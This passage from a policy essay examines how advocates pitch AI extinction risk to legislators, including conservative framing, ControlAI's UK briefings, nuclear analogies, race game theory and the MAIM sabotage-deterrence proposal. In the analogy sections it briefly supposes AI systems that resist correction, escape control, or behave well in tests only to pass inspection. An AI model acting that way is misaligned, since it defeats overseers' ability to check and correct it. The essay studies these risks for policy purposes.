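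This approach can work on someone who thinks a superintelligence would be harmless, because they can still be horrified by a world without work or marriage. It doesn't help with someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away, since the unemployment it would cause is as distant as the extinction. Miller partly dealt with this by mentioning things that are already happening, such as students using chatbots to cheat and companies selling AI girlfriends. These examples make the subject feel closer, but a legislator could respond to them with rules on homework and companion apps without regulating superintelligence.

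Miller judged the talk "pretty successful". He had good questions from the audience, many enquiries from conservative media and an interview with Steve Bannon's programme, *War Room*. This is evidence of interest, but nobody asked the audience before and after the talk how likely they thought extinction was. The audience probably needed little convincing that the AI industry was bad, since nearly every speaker on the subject was hostile to the technology companies. Some speakers also rejected the argument about competing with China. Michael Toscano of the Family First Technology Initiative said that beating China was no reason to give up a happier future for one's children.

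Some of what Miller told them was also wrong or exaggerated. He said that almost everyone in AI regards superintelligence as Russian roulette and disagrees only about whether the revolver holds one round or five. Even one round in six chambers is a risk of about 17%, but the median researcher in the large survey by Grace and colleagues gave 5%. He also said that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think doom is. When a reader challenged this, Miller narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and safety. The narrower claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that doom is likely, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

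Miller and AE Studio argued for incompatible American policies. AE Studio's case supports funding alignment research while letting companies continue developing AI. Miller's supports a worldwide ban on superintelligence, enforced by treaty, and making its developers social outcasts. AE Studio wanted America to lead in both power and safety. Miller compared the race with China to two drivers heading for the same cliff, who will both stop once they see it. They also disagree about alignment research. Miller sees no prospect that technical safety work will slow reckless development and thinks companies often use it to look responsible.

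AE Studio's argument will appeal to Republicans who admire American technology and want to beat China, while Miller's will appeal to those who think technology companies are the enemy. Neither account shows that its argument works on the other group, or on people who have no strong view of Silicon Valley.

### Populists, clergy and the Pro-Human Assembly

Several conservatives with far larger followings than Miller's also attack AI, though often for reasons unrelated to extinction. At the same conference, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke about unemployment, and other speakers discussed censorship and transhumanism, the movement to improve or surpass human nature through technology. Bannon, who closed the conference, granted that AI could do great good but warned of "a downside that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". He objected above all to letting people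 in Silicon Valley, whose loyalty to America he doubted, make decisions for everyone else, and the crowd applauded. In his own talk, Miller cited Pope Leo XIV, who had said that AI poses new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

The Pro-Human Assembly, held in Washington on 15 September 2026, brought Bannon together with Bernie Sanders. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as complaining that the public has had almost no say in the AI revolution and that a handful of the world's richest people are making the decisions. Bannon's complaint is similar, which explains how the two could share a programme. A person can agree with this complaint and still think there is no chance of extinction.

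Such allies should not be counted as converts to the case for existential risk. A critic of Miller's strategy argued that many of the complaints at the conference were essentially that AI had the wrong politics, and that a company could satisfy the people making them by building a chatbot that shares their views. Miller replied by asking how many Trump supporters the critic had actually talked to about AI safety. The question was fair, but it didn't answer the argument, which relied on quotations from the conference and the movement's past behaviour. The critic also predicted that much of the movement would follow Trump if he decided AI was good. The Fox News poll of March 2026 gives Miller some support on that point, since MAGA supporters were more worried than voters in general about AI taking control, whatever Trump thought of it.

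Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, released a video on the day of the Assembly calling for mandatory safeguards and warning about loss of human control. He said AI should not be a partisan issue, but in the same message he accused technology investors of bankrolling Trump's return to office in exchange for a free hand on AI. Whether or not the accusation is true, a Republican who hears it is likely to conclude that AI is a Democratic issue.

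### Conservatives who reject the case

One of the fullest replies to AE Studio came from a reader who described himself as a severe sceptic of "all the AI doom stuff" and a centrist who had been voting for conservatives. He agreed that conservatives oppose the destruction of humanity, but said they think it very unlikely because "AI has not been conclusively shown to have any ability in this direction". He said people fear nuclear weapons because they have seen what those weapons do. He also said the left constantly overstates disasters, such as climate change, so everyone else finds it easy to stop listening.

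He was suspicious of alignment itself because companies that he regards as left-wing decide how their models behave. "Why should a conservative favor alignment which is aligning it against them?" he asked. He would rather have AI aligned to its user. The term AE Studio was promoting therefore put him off for reasons unrelated to extinction. He thought the pitch could work if advocates first convinced people that AI would soon have the powers they fear. In 2024 he considered that a tough sell because the technology was so obviously limited, an objection on which two more years of progress bear directly.

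Other conservatives are enthusiastic about the industry. In a speech at Miller's conference, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, ranked technology founders alongside America's Founding Fathers. Miller then took the microphone and told him that the AI industry shared almost none of the attendees' beliefs.

Some Republican lawmakers have worries about AI that could lead them in the opposite direction from the advocates. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes a roundtable in April at which members of both parties discussed their worries. William Timmons, a Republican from South Carolina, asked about pornographic fakes. John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. McGuire's worry is about losing control of a machine,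 but the obvious remedy is to build weapons that follow orders more reliably.

### Is it manipulative to borrow an audience's values?

Psychologists call arguing from values the audience already holds "moral reframing", and some have tested it in experiments. One reader of Miller's talk objected to the technique on principle. The reader was pleased that someone was warning conservatives about AI takeover, but doubted that Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, really opposed atheism and genetic engineering. If he didn't, the reader thought it was disrespectful and manipulative to talk as though he did.

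Miller answered that he had considered himself an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. But he does believe that atheists in AI safety have been too dismissive of religion to reach believers, and that transhumanism has turned into contempt for people as they are. This partly defends him, since he does fear what he told the audience to fear, but people who hear a speaker call superintelligence a false god will probably assume that he believes in God.

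Kaj Sotala, who commented on the talk, liked the idea of finding common ground with conservatives but didn't think Miller had done that. Miller counted "Rationalists", an online community that includes many people who work on AI safety, among those who worship superintelligence. Sotala expected conservatives who believed this to discount some of the people who know most about the risk. Miller replied that regulation and treaties won't be enough and that moral stigma is "the main lever of social power that we have". He may be right about stigma, but lawmakers who want to write a workable treaty will need technical advice from some of the people he wants them to shun.

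AE Studio faced a different complaint, that any mention of party or ideology would turn AI into another fight like the one over masks during the pandemic. The objector asked why good arguments couldn't be made without reference to politics. AE Studio replied that AI safety was already becoming partisan, because the left was attaching unrelated social causes to it and the right was coming to see it as "woke" obstruction, so somebody had to explain why conservatives should care. It cited a letter asking OpenAI about its safety procedures, which five Democrats and no Republicans had signed. Five signatures are weak evidence of polarisation, though the party gap did widen later. Nobody knows whether appeals aimed at conservatives slowed the widening or were too few to matter.

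A speaker can choose the reasons that matter most to an audience without deceiving anyone, as long as the reasons are real and the speaker doesn't hide anything the audience would want to know. Orpheus's briefings show how easy it is to fail the second condition. Orpheus believed superintelligence was dangerous but listed it among several threats and seldom emphasised it, and later wanted to give it more prominence. Orpheus felt that the culture among people working on AI policy discouraged directness to a surprising degree, but also thought that some people in Washington would lose influence by being fully direct.

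### One message for every party

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, deliberately makes its case in direct terms. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), Leticia García Martínez describes briefing British parliamentarians of all parties. She expected large differences between parties but found that other things mattered more, such as whether a lawmaker had a background in computer science or a child who works in technology. She advises advocates never to change the message to please a party, because lawmakers talk to each other and will notice.

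Her advice might not work in Washington, because British Conservatives differ from Republicans and Britain has no leading role in the race with China for its politicians to fear losing. But ControlAI takes the same line in America, where it calls its work "strictly non-partisan" and presents superintelligence as a risk to national and global security.

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35% and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), explains what she told them.

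She begins by handing the parliamentarian the 2023 statement and letting them read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. If she opened by asserting that AI could cause extinction, a listener would ask how she knows. If the listener suspects that executives are hyping their products, she points to Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out. She waits until after this to explain that developers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, and so can't inspect them as they would ordinary software.

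The doubts García Martínez met were often unspoken assumptions. One parliamentarian believed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. She asked whether boards always manage to prevent harm, and reports that most people quickly see that they don't. A staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She found that concrete examples helped with this sort of doubt, and jokes that a robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. Others despaired because governments had failed to control even social media. Another listener interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", so she now brings up practical steps earlier in the meeting.

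ControlAI measures its success by whether parliamentarians publicly support its campaign statement. By May 2025, about one in three of those she met had done so. The total had passed 100 by February 2026, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports 125 by 5 May 2026. ControlAI's list of supporters includes Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Sir John Whittingdale, both Conservatives.

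A public signature is better evidence than a polite conversation, since a politician may have to defend it, but it is less clear what it reveals about the politician's beliefs. In the first sentence of the statement, signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. They then say that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. They don't have to give a probability of extinction or say that they personally expect it. A peer who puts the risk at one in a million but is worried about cyberattacks could honestly sign. ControlAI itself describes the signatures in two ways. García Martínez writes that signatories acknowledged the concern about extinction, while *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* refers to lawmakers who recognise superintelligence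 as a national security threat.

Staffers and MPs warned García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She kept the word and some people did sign, though more might have signed without it.

The share who signed after a meeting rose from a third to 48.5%, according to lgonza and the co-author. This figure excludes anyone who supported the campaign before being briefed. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and 48.5% of 160 is about 78, so about 47 of the 125 signatories seem to have joined without a briefing to persuade them. This estimate is rough because some meetings were follow-ups and several people may have attended the same one. The writers estimate that between five and ten signed because of constituents' emails alone. García Martínez says that after 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues and each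 new signature took less work.

The later signatories may therefore have been influenced by people they trusted as much as by the argument. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI. Her listeners were not a random sample either. At first she looked for parliamentarians already interested in AI. When she later wrote to others without an introduction, those who accepted a 45-minute briefing were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored her.

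ControlAI could have measured the effect of the briefings themselves by choosing at random which parliamentarians to invite first, since three people couldn't meet them all at once. It could then have compared how many in each group signed or spoke in Parliament before the second group's turn came. Colleagues in different groups would still have influenced each other, making the briefings look less effective than they were, but the comparison would have been far better than none.

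lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and conclude that it is among the fastest at winning support in Parliament. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft. Their case is weaker if one counts only MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster are MPs, a rate of roughly 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is about the same rate. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 in one year. MPs already knew both of those causes well, so matching Zero Hour's rate with an unfamiliar one is still impressive.

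The campaign has also led to action in Parliament. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, working with ControlAI, tabled an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, including Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* that in July the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading ControlAI's push to have AI formally recognised as a security threat. But most of these supporters are not ministers. lgonza and a co-author found that from late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 meetings with the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

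Companies can also change lawmakers' minds. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House task force on AI, had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. He said more of his colleagues were openly questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous. Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began, according to lgonza and the co-author. He had been "freaked out" by advanced models in 2023, but a year later he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on them. Before he could legislate, he told Politico, "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

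## Security and deterrence analogies and where they fail

Advocates often answer a question like Lieu's by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, a threat that legislators already take seriously. The comparison makes an unfamiliar danger easier to picture, but it doesn't settle what to do about it. Someone who accepts that superintelligence is like the atomic bomb could decide that America should build it first, sabotage anyone else who tries, or join the other great powers in banning it by treaty.

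### Ranking extinction with nuclear war

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

The analogy with nuclear war works best as an appeal to consistency. Most people think nuclear war is unlikely in any given year, but governments work hard to prevent it because the damage would be immense and would cross borders. Both reasons also apply to a superintelligence that escapes control. A senator who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% can't dismiss it as improbable unless he would also dismiss a 2% chance of nuclear war.

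The comparison is much weaker as evidence that the danger exists. Nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945, whereas the case that people could lose control of a superintelligence rests on reasoning about a machine that nobody has built. The conservative reader who answered AE Studio made roughly this objection. The statement can't answer that objection because it describes no mechanism and relies on the names of the people who signed.

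Nuclear war also differs from loss of control in how it starts, because somebody has to order it. An AI system could stop following orders even under a careful government, so keeping the technology away from reckless leaders would not be enough. Pandemics are a closer match in this respect. A virus can escape from a well-run laboratory and copy itself without anyone wanting it to, though it doesn't foresee and resist attempts to contain it.

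Listeners may also wonder why company heads who list their own technology alongside nuclear war as a risk keep building it. A common explanation is that someone less careful would otherwise build it first, but this makes the danger a reason to move faster instead of more cautiously.

### The Manhattan Project

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly look to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, for lessons about superintelligence. The comparison partly holds, because rapid progress in AI also takes huge sums, scarce equipment and a few gifted scientists, and a government might hope to gain a decisive military advantage by bringing them together. The natural conclusion is that America should do this before China does. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission,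 which advises Congress, proposed such a programme.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue against a Manhattan Project for AI because they think China would respond to it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Germany and Japan never came close to attacking the laboratory at Los Alamos, whereas the data centres behind the most advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Security at most AI laboratories is also lax, so a capable foreign government could follow the work and interfere with it.

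The same history supplies an argument for caution. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a threshold of about three in a million, above which the work should stop. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, from the survey by Grace and colleagues, is nearly 17,000 times as high. The comparison is limited, because the physicists could calculate whether air would burn, while the AI researchers were giving opinions. A sceptic can add that the atmosphere did not catch fire, but the physicists did their calculation before the test, and nobody knows how to do an equivalent one for a superintelligence.

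*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a crash programme to build superintelligence are also reasons against it. People want such a programme because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a rival has a reason to go to war to prevent it. A system that could defeat any army might also defeat its owners, and if it obeyed them, courts and voters might be unable to restrain those owners. Supposing that superintelligence will be less powerful avoids this argument but also removes much of the reason for hurrying.

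AE Studio wanted a Manhattan Project for alignment, on the scale of the original but without the aim of building a weapon. This version of the analogy has a different weakness, because alignment researchers have no test like the explosion that showed the Los Alamos scientists they had succeeded. A system that behaves well while people can still correct it may behave differently once they can't.

### Alignment as "military-grade engineering"

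AE Studio's other military comparison is more modest. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) thinks alignment will go from apparent burden to competitive advantage, as two military technologies did. He recalls that military leaders thought the F-16's designers naive for wanting a light, agile fighter, but the plane outperformed heavier ones and air forces around the world bought it. Precision guidance, he adds, went from million-dollar prototypes to affordable parts. Rosenblatt was writing when many people in Washington took "safety" to mean compliance costs, shortly after Vice President JD Vance had urged a summit in Paris to think about opportunity instead.

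Rosenblatt's best evidence is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, and companies adopted it because it made their products better. Rosenblatt wants the government to encourage more such work with grants, computing credits and preference in federal contracts. He would also reserve some computing power at data centres on federal land for alignment research, and none of these measures requires anyone to slow AI development.

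Engineers make a fighter jet reliable by testing it, finding out how it fails and fixing it. Each failure destroys an aircraft and perhaps kills a pilot, but the engineers can try again. If a superintelligence resisted correction, its makers might not get a second attempt. A sufficiently capable AI system might also perform well in tests just to pass inspection, which a fighter jet can't do.

Rosenblatt lists ten papers in which alignment methods improved performance. Several are about solving mathematical problems or making fewer factual errors, which has little bearing on whether a far more capable system would let people switch it off. Another presents a way to reduce the alignment tax, which implies that there was one in that case, although Rosenblatt credits the method with "minimal loss" of a model's earlier knowledge. He grants that not every technique will bring a net benefit. His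 evidence does show that safety work can improve performance, which is enough to justify some subsidies, but legislators should not infer from it that the market will solve the harder problem of keeping far more capable systems willing to be switched off.

### The arms race with China

All these arguments assume that America is in a race. As in the Cold War, two powerful governments distrust each other, neither can see clearly what the other is doing, and each fears coming second. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the research organisation RAND, predicts that the contest will intensify as the wider rivalry does. Legislators who see AI as a race will naturally want America to develop it faster.

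The race analogy wrongly implies a finish line, according to Lawfare, because weapons technology has always spread to other countries with the means to build it, and software is easier to copy than most weapons. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* instead describes a marathon, which the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy will win. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that accidents and misuse count against a country's gains over a long contest, so managing risk well is a competitive advantage. Even someone who regards extinction from AI as science fiction could accept that reason for safety rules.

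This picture fails if one country can pull far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country might do this by letting AI systems conduct AI research without people. Once the research runs at machine speed, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it.

It is also unclear how much the winner would gain. LawAI argues that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human mental work, leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, because its rivals can still destroy it. If AGI undermines deterrence, LawAI argues, the world becomes more dangerous whoever wins, because threatened countries will take great risks to keep their ability to strike back. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that AGI will undermine deterrence. Delaney, in *Crucial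 Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, sees strong reasons to doubt it, because governments can disconnect nuclear command systems from outside networks and an attack that disabled most of an arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads. In exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants' views on whether reaching AGI first brought a lasting advantage influenced how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise a crisis.

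### The race as a game

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a prisoner's dilemma as a simple model of a nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a country that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build, each spends 1 and takes nothing. A country is then better off building whatever its rival does, since it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and −1 instead of −2 if the rival builds. So both build and end up with −1, although both would have had 0 if neither had built.

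AI adds the possibility that the race itself ruins both countries. Suppose winning alone is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and mutual restraint or a tied race is worth 0. If anyone races, there is a probability p that humans lose control of AI, which is worth −100 to each country. A country that races alone then expects 10 × (1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. The other expected values are calculated the same way.

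| What the two countries do | Expected payoff to the first country | If p = 5% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 10 − 110p | 4.5 | −12 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −10 − 90p | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −100p | −5 | −20 |

At 5% this is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is better whatever the rival does. Once p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, 10 − 110p is negative, and a country does better to hold back if its rival does. But if the rival races, racing is still the better choice for any p below 1. At 20%, for example, a country whose rival races gets −20 if it joins in and −28 if it doesn't.

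Miller told his audience that nobody would be tempted to defect from a ban once the major powers realised that superintelligence meant suicide. In this game he is right about temptation if both governments put the risk above 9%. His own estimate, from one in six to five in six, is well above that, but the median researcher's estimate of 5% is below it. He is too optimistic when he says that the two sides can "easily" coordinate, because each also has to believe that the other will hold back.

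The higher p is, the less a country needs to trust its rival. At 10%, it should hold back only if it is at least 90% sure that its rival will. At one in six, Miller's lowest figure, it needs to be 50% sure, and at one in two only 10% sure. Persuasion and verification can therefore partly substitute for each other. A government convinced that the danger is greater will accept weaker inspections, and better inspections can win over one that is only moderately worried. But inspections can't help much below 9%, because a government would then race even if it knew its rival had stopped, and only a penalty for cheating would restrain it.

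Persuading one country isn't enough either. If America thinks an AI race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and China thinks the chance is 5%, China will race whatever America does. America will expect this and race too, despite its higher estimate.

All these thresholds depend on invented payoffs. If winning is worth 50 and losing −50, the temptation to race alone persists until p reaches one in three. If winning and losing keep their original values but loss of control is worth −1,000 instead of −100, the temptation ends at about 1%. The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Under the original payoffs, if one country racing creates a 20% risk, a second should stay out if joining would raise the risk above 28%. Advocates could use this to answer the claim that America must race because China will, but they would have to show that two reckless projects are considerably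 more dangerous than one.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches similar conclusions with a more general model. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development, and it is certain that one of them will build AGI. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing an accelerating rival has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

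Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B), where A is the payoff from winning and B the payoff from losing. If this gain exceeds the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, both careful development and a race can be stable. Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Acceleration is then worth 0.2 × 60, or 12, so a shared cost of 10 would not stop a race. If care takes less time and x is 0.4, acceleration is worth only 6, which is less than the same cost. The dispute over finish lines matters here because if the loser can quickly copy the winner, A and B are close together and there is little reason to hurry.

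In Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, the countries can cooperate more easily if careful development brings large benefits along the way and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Each can then punish the other's cheating by accelerating later. But a country can't punish cheating it doesn't detect, so cooperation still depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma because they assume that racing is very dangerous and that states put survival first. The disagreement is mostly about the size of the danger and the prize, which more game theory won't settle.

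### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, so that states can rely less on trust. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The analogy is with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which America and the Soviet Union each expected a nuclear attack to bring devastating retaliation. The main target of MAIM is what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Ordinary uses of AI would continue.

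The threats form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training. It could then move to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. Delaney's list also includes assassinating researchers and, at the top, exploding a nuclear weapon high above America to destroy its electronics.

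As Delaney explains, MAIM is partly a prediction that China and the United States would sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. It is also a recommendation that governments make this situation more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that governments agree on what each regards as intolerable, publish the steps of the escalation ladder, allow inspections, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

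MAIM can work only if a state can detect a rival's project, recognise when it has become intolerable, stop it, and keep the resulting conflict small. Critics have attacked all four conditions.

A rival's AI progress is harder to detect than missiles were. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments can't reliably observe each other's progress, and that a sudden breakthrough could take a rival by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes every race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't see, but it would need that threat to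 obtain the inspections that would reveal the activity. It could threaten other targets until the rival accepted inspections, but MIRI notes that states have good reason to resist this sort of blackmail.

MIRI also thinks that a red line at fully automated research comes too late. The final step from permitted work to a decisive weapon might be short, and a country could approach the line in small increments, none of which seems worth a war. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because general improvements in programming also make a model better at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response but have never said how destructive it would have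 to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The power grid is a weaker precedent than they suggest. Nobody knows whether the vague threat prevented an attack or no rival wanted to make one. And everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas outsiders might not notice that a laboratory had removed the last humans from its research. Delaney gives a better example. No treaty specifies what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. Vague limits can restrain a rival to some degree, but with superintelligence a single failure could be catastrophic.

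Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers can restore a model from a saved copy and cut the power before a cyberattack reaches every machine. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games that MIRI's writer had seen, America and China sabotaged each other constantly and both kept advancing, though this is a small and informal sample.

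Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that gives up its AI project under threat loses about as much as it would if the project were sabotaged, so it may as well try. In the worked game, with p at 5%, racing alone is worth 4.5. If a rival stops nine bids in ten and a failed bid leaves everyone at 0, racing is worth 0.45, which still beats restraint. If a failed bid instead leaves the racing state at −1, racing is worth −0.45 and the threat works.

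Real projects cost billions, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that protecting one against sabotage would cost even more. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a determined racer, because the threats could slow it and steer it away from the riskiest methods. But these costs may look small compared with the prize of world domination. MIRI concludes that states would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to start a war.

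Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, explains that nuclear deterrence is stable because each side can see incoming missiles, knows who fired them and can be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive to strike back. Sabotage of a data centre may have none of these features. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need them because it stops a project in advance and doesn't depend on retaliation. In their view, the risk of sabotage deters whether or not the victim knows who did it.

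That reply is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early attacks can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. An unexplained fault in a data centre does not send that signal, and the rival might blame bad engineering or the wrong country. Their example of pre-emption is America's effort to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The more relevant precedent may be the American decision in the early 1960s not to attack China's nuclear programme, after officials had considered doing so.

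*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes. That is why proponents of MAIM don't want states to protect their data centres too well. Delaney's list of policies for people who favour MAIM includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can look inside and can disable a system without bombing it. But this could also help thieves, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They would need security that stops criminals but lets in Chinese intelligence, which seems hard to build.

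Hendrycks and Khoja argue that complaints about MAIM are often complaints about superintelligence races in general. They are right that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other even without MAIM. But advising states to stay vulnerable and prepare attacks is a choice, and critics can fairly judge that choice by its own effects.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, roughly estimates the chance that MAIM would restrain America. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that America would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Raising each figure by ten points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.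 These are one person's judgements, but even at the highest estimate, MAIM is more likely to fail than succeed. A six-month delay is also far short of the years of stability that its proponents hope for.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, goes further than most critics by treating the proposal as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

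### Building first, sabotage or a treaty

Advocates can draw opposite policies from the Cold War because they disagree about which part of it matters. Some emphasise 1945, when one country had built a powerful weapon first. That example suits people who expect a large benefit from winning and a small chance of losing control. Others emphasise deterrence, in which rivals restrained each other without being friends. This suits people who fear a rival's victory and don't trust its promises. Advocates who emphasise arms control point out that enemies still agreed to limits and checked that the other side kept to them.

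Even those who draw on nuclear deterrence disagree about what it implies for AI. America and the Soviet Union put missiles on submarines that could survive a surprise attack, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on such stabilising developments to recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem, while MAIM's proponents draw on the same rivalry to recommend that AI projects stay vulnerable. The choice matters because great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars, as *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out.

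Delaney shows that these disagreements lead to different practical policies. People who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should want China to worry more about superintelligence. People who prefer the race should want fortified data centres and a promise of severe retaliation against sabotage. Both groups have reason to support research on verification, because it keeps an agreement possible.

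A treaty would still rely on the threat of force. MIRI recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, proposed in 2023 that countries agree to stop developing the most advanced AI and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. MAIM could also end in such an attack, but signatories to a treaty would have agreed in advance on what justifies one. MIRI would set the limit much earlier than MAIM does, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors can find factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge how independently an AI system is doing research. MIRI accepts that its earlier limit would delay some of AI's benefits.

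Arms control offers mixed precedents for such a treaty. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear agreements and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where a shared danger led adversaries to restrain themselves. But the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could help, since wary governments won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. They suggest checking the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres.

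The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, promotes *Superintelligence Strategy* partly as a way to ensure American leadership. Endorsing MAIM, like signing ControlAI's statement, therefore doesn't necessarily show a belief in existential risk. A senator who is certain that a superintelligence would always obey its owners has, if anything, more reason to support sabotaging a Chinese one.

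## Message comparisons and focus groups

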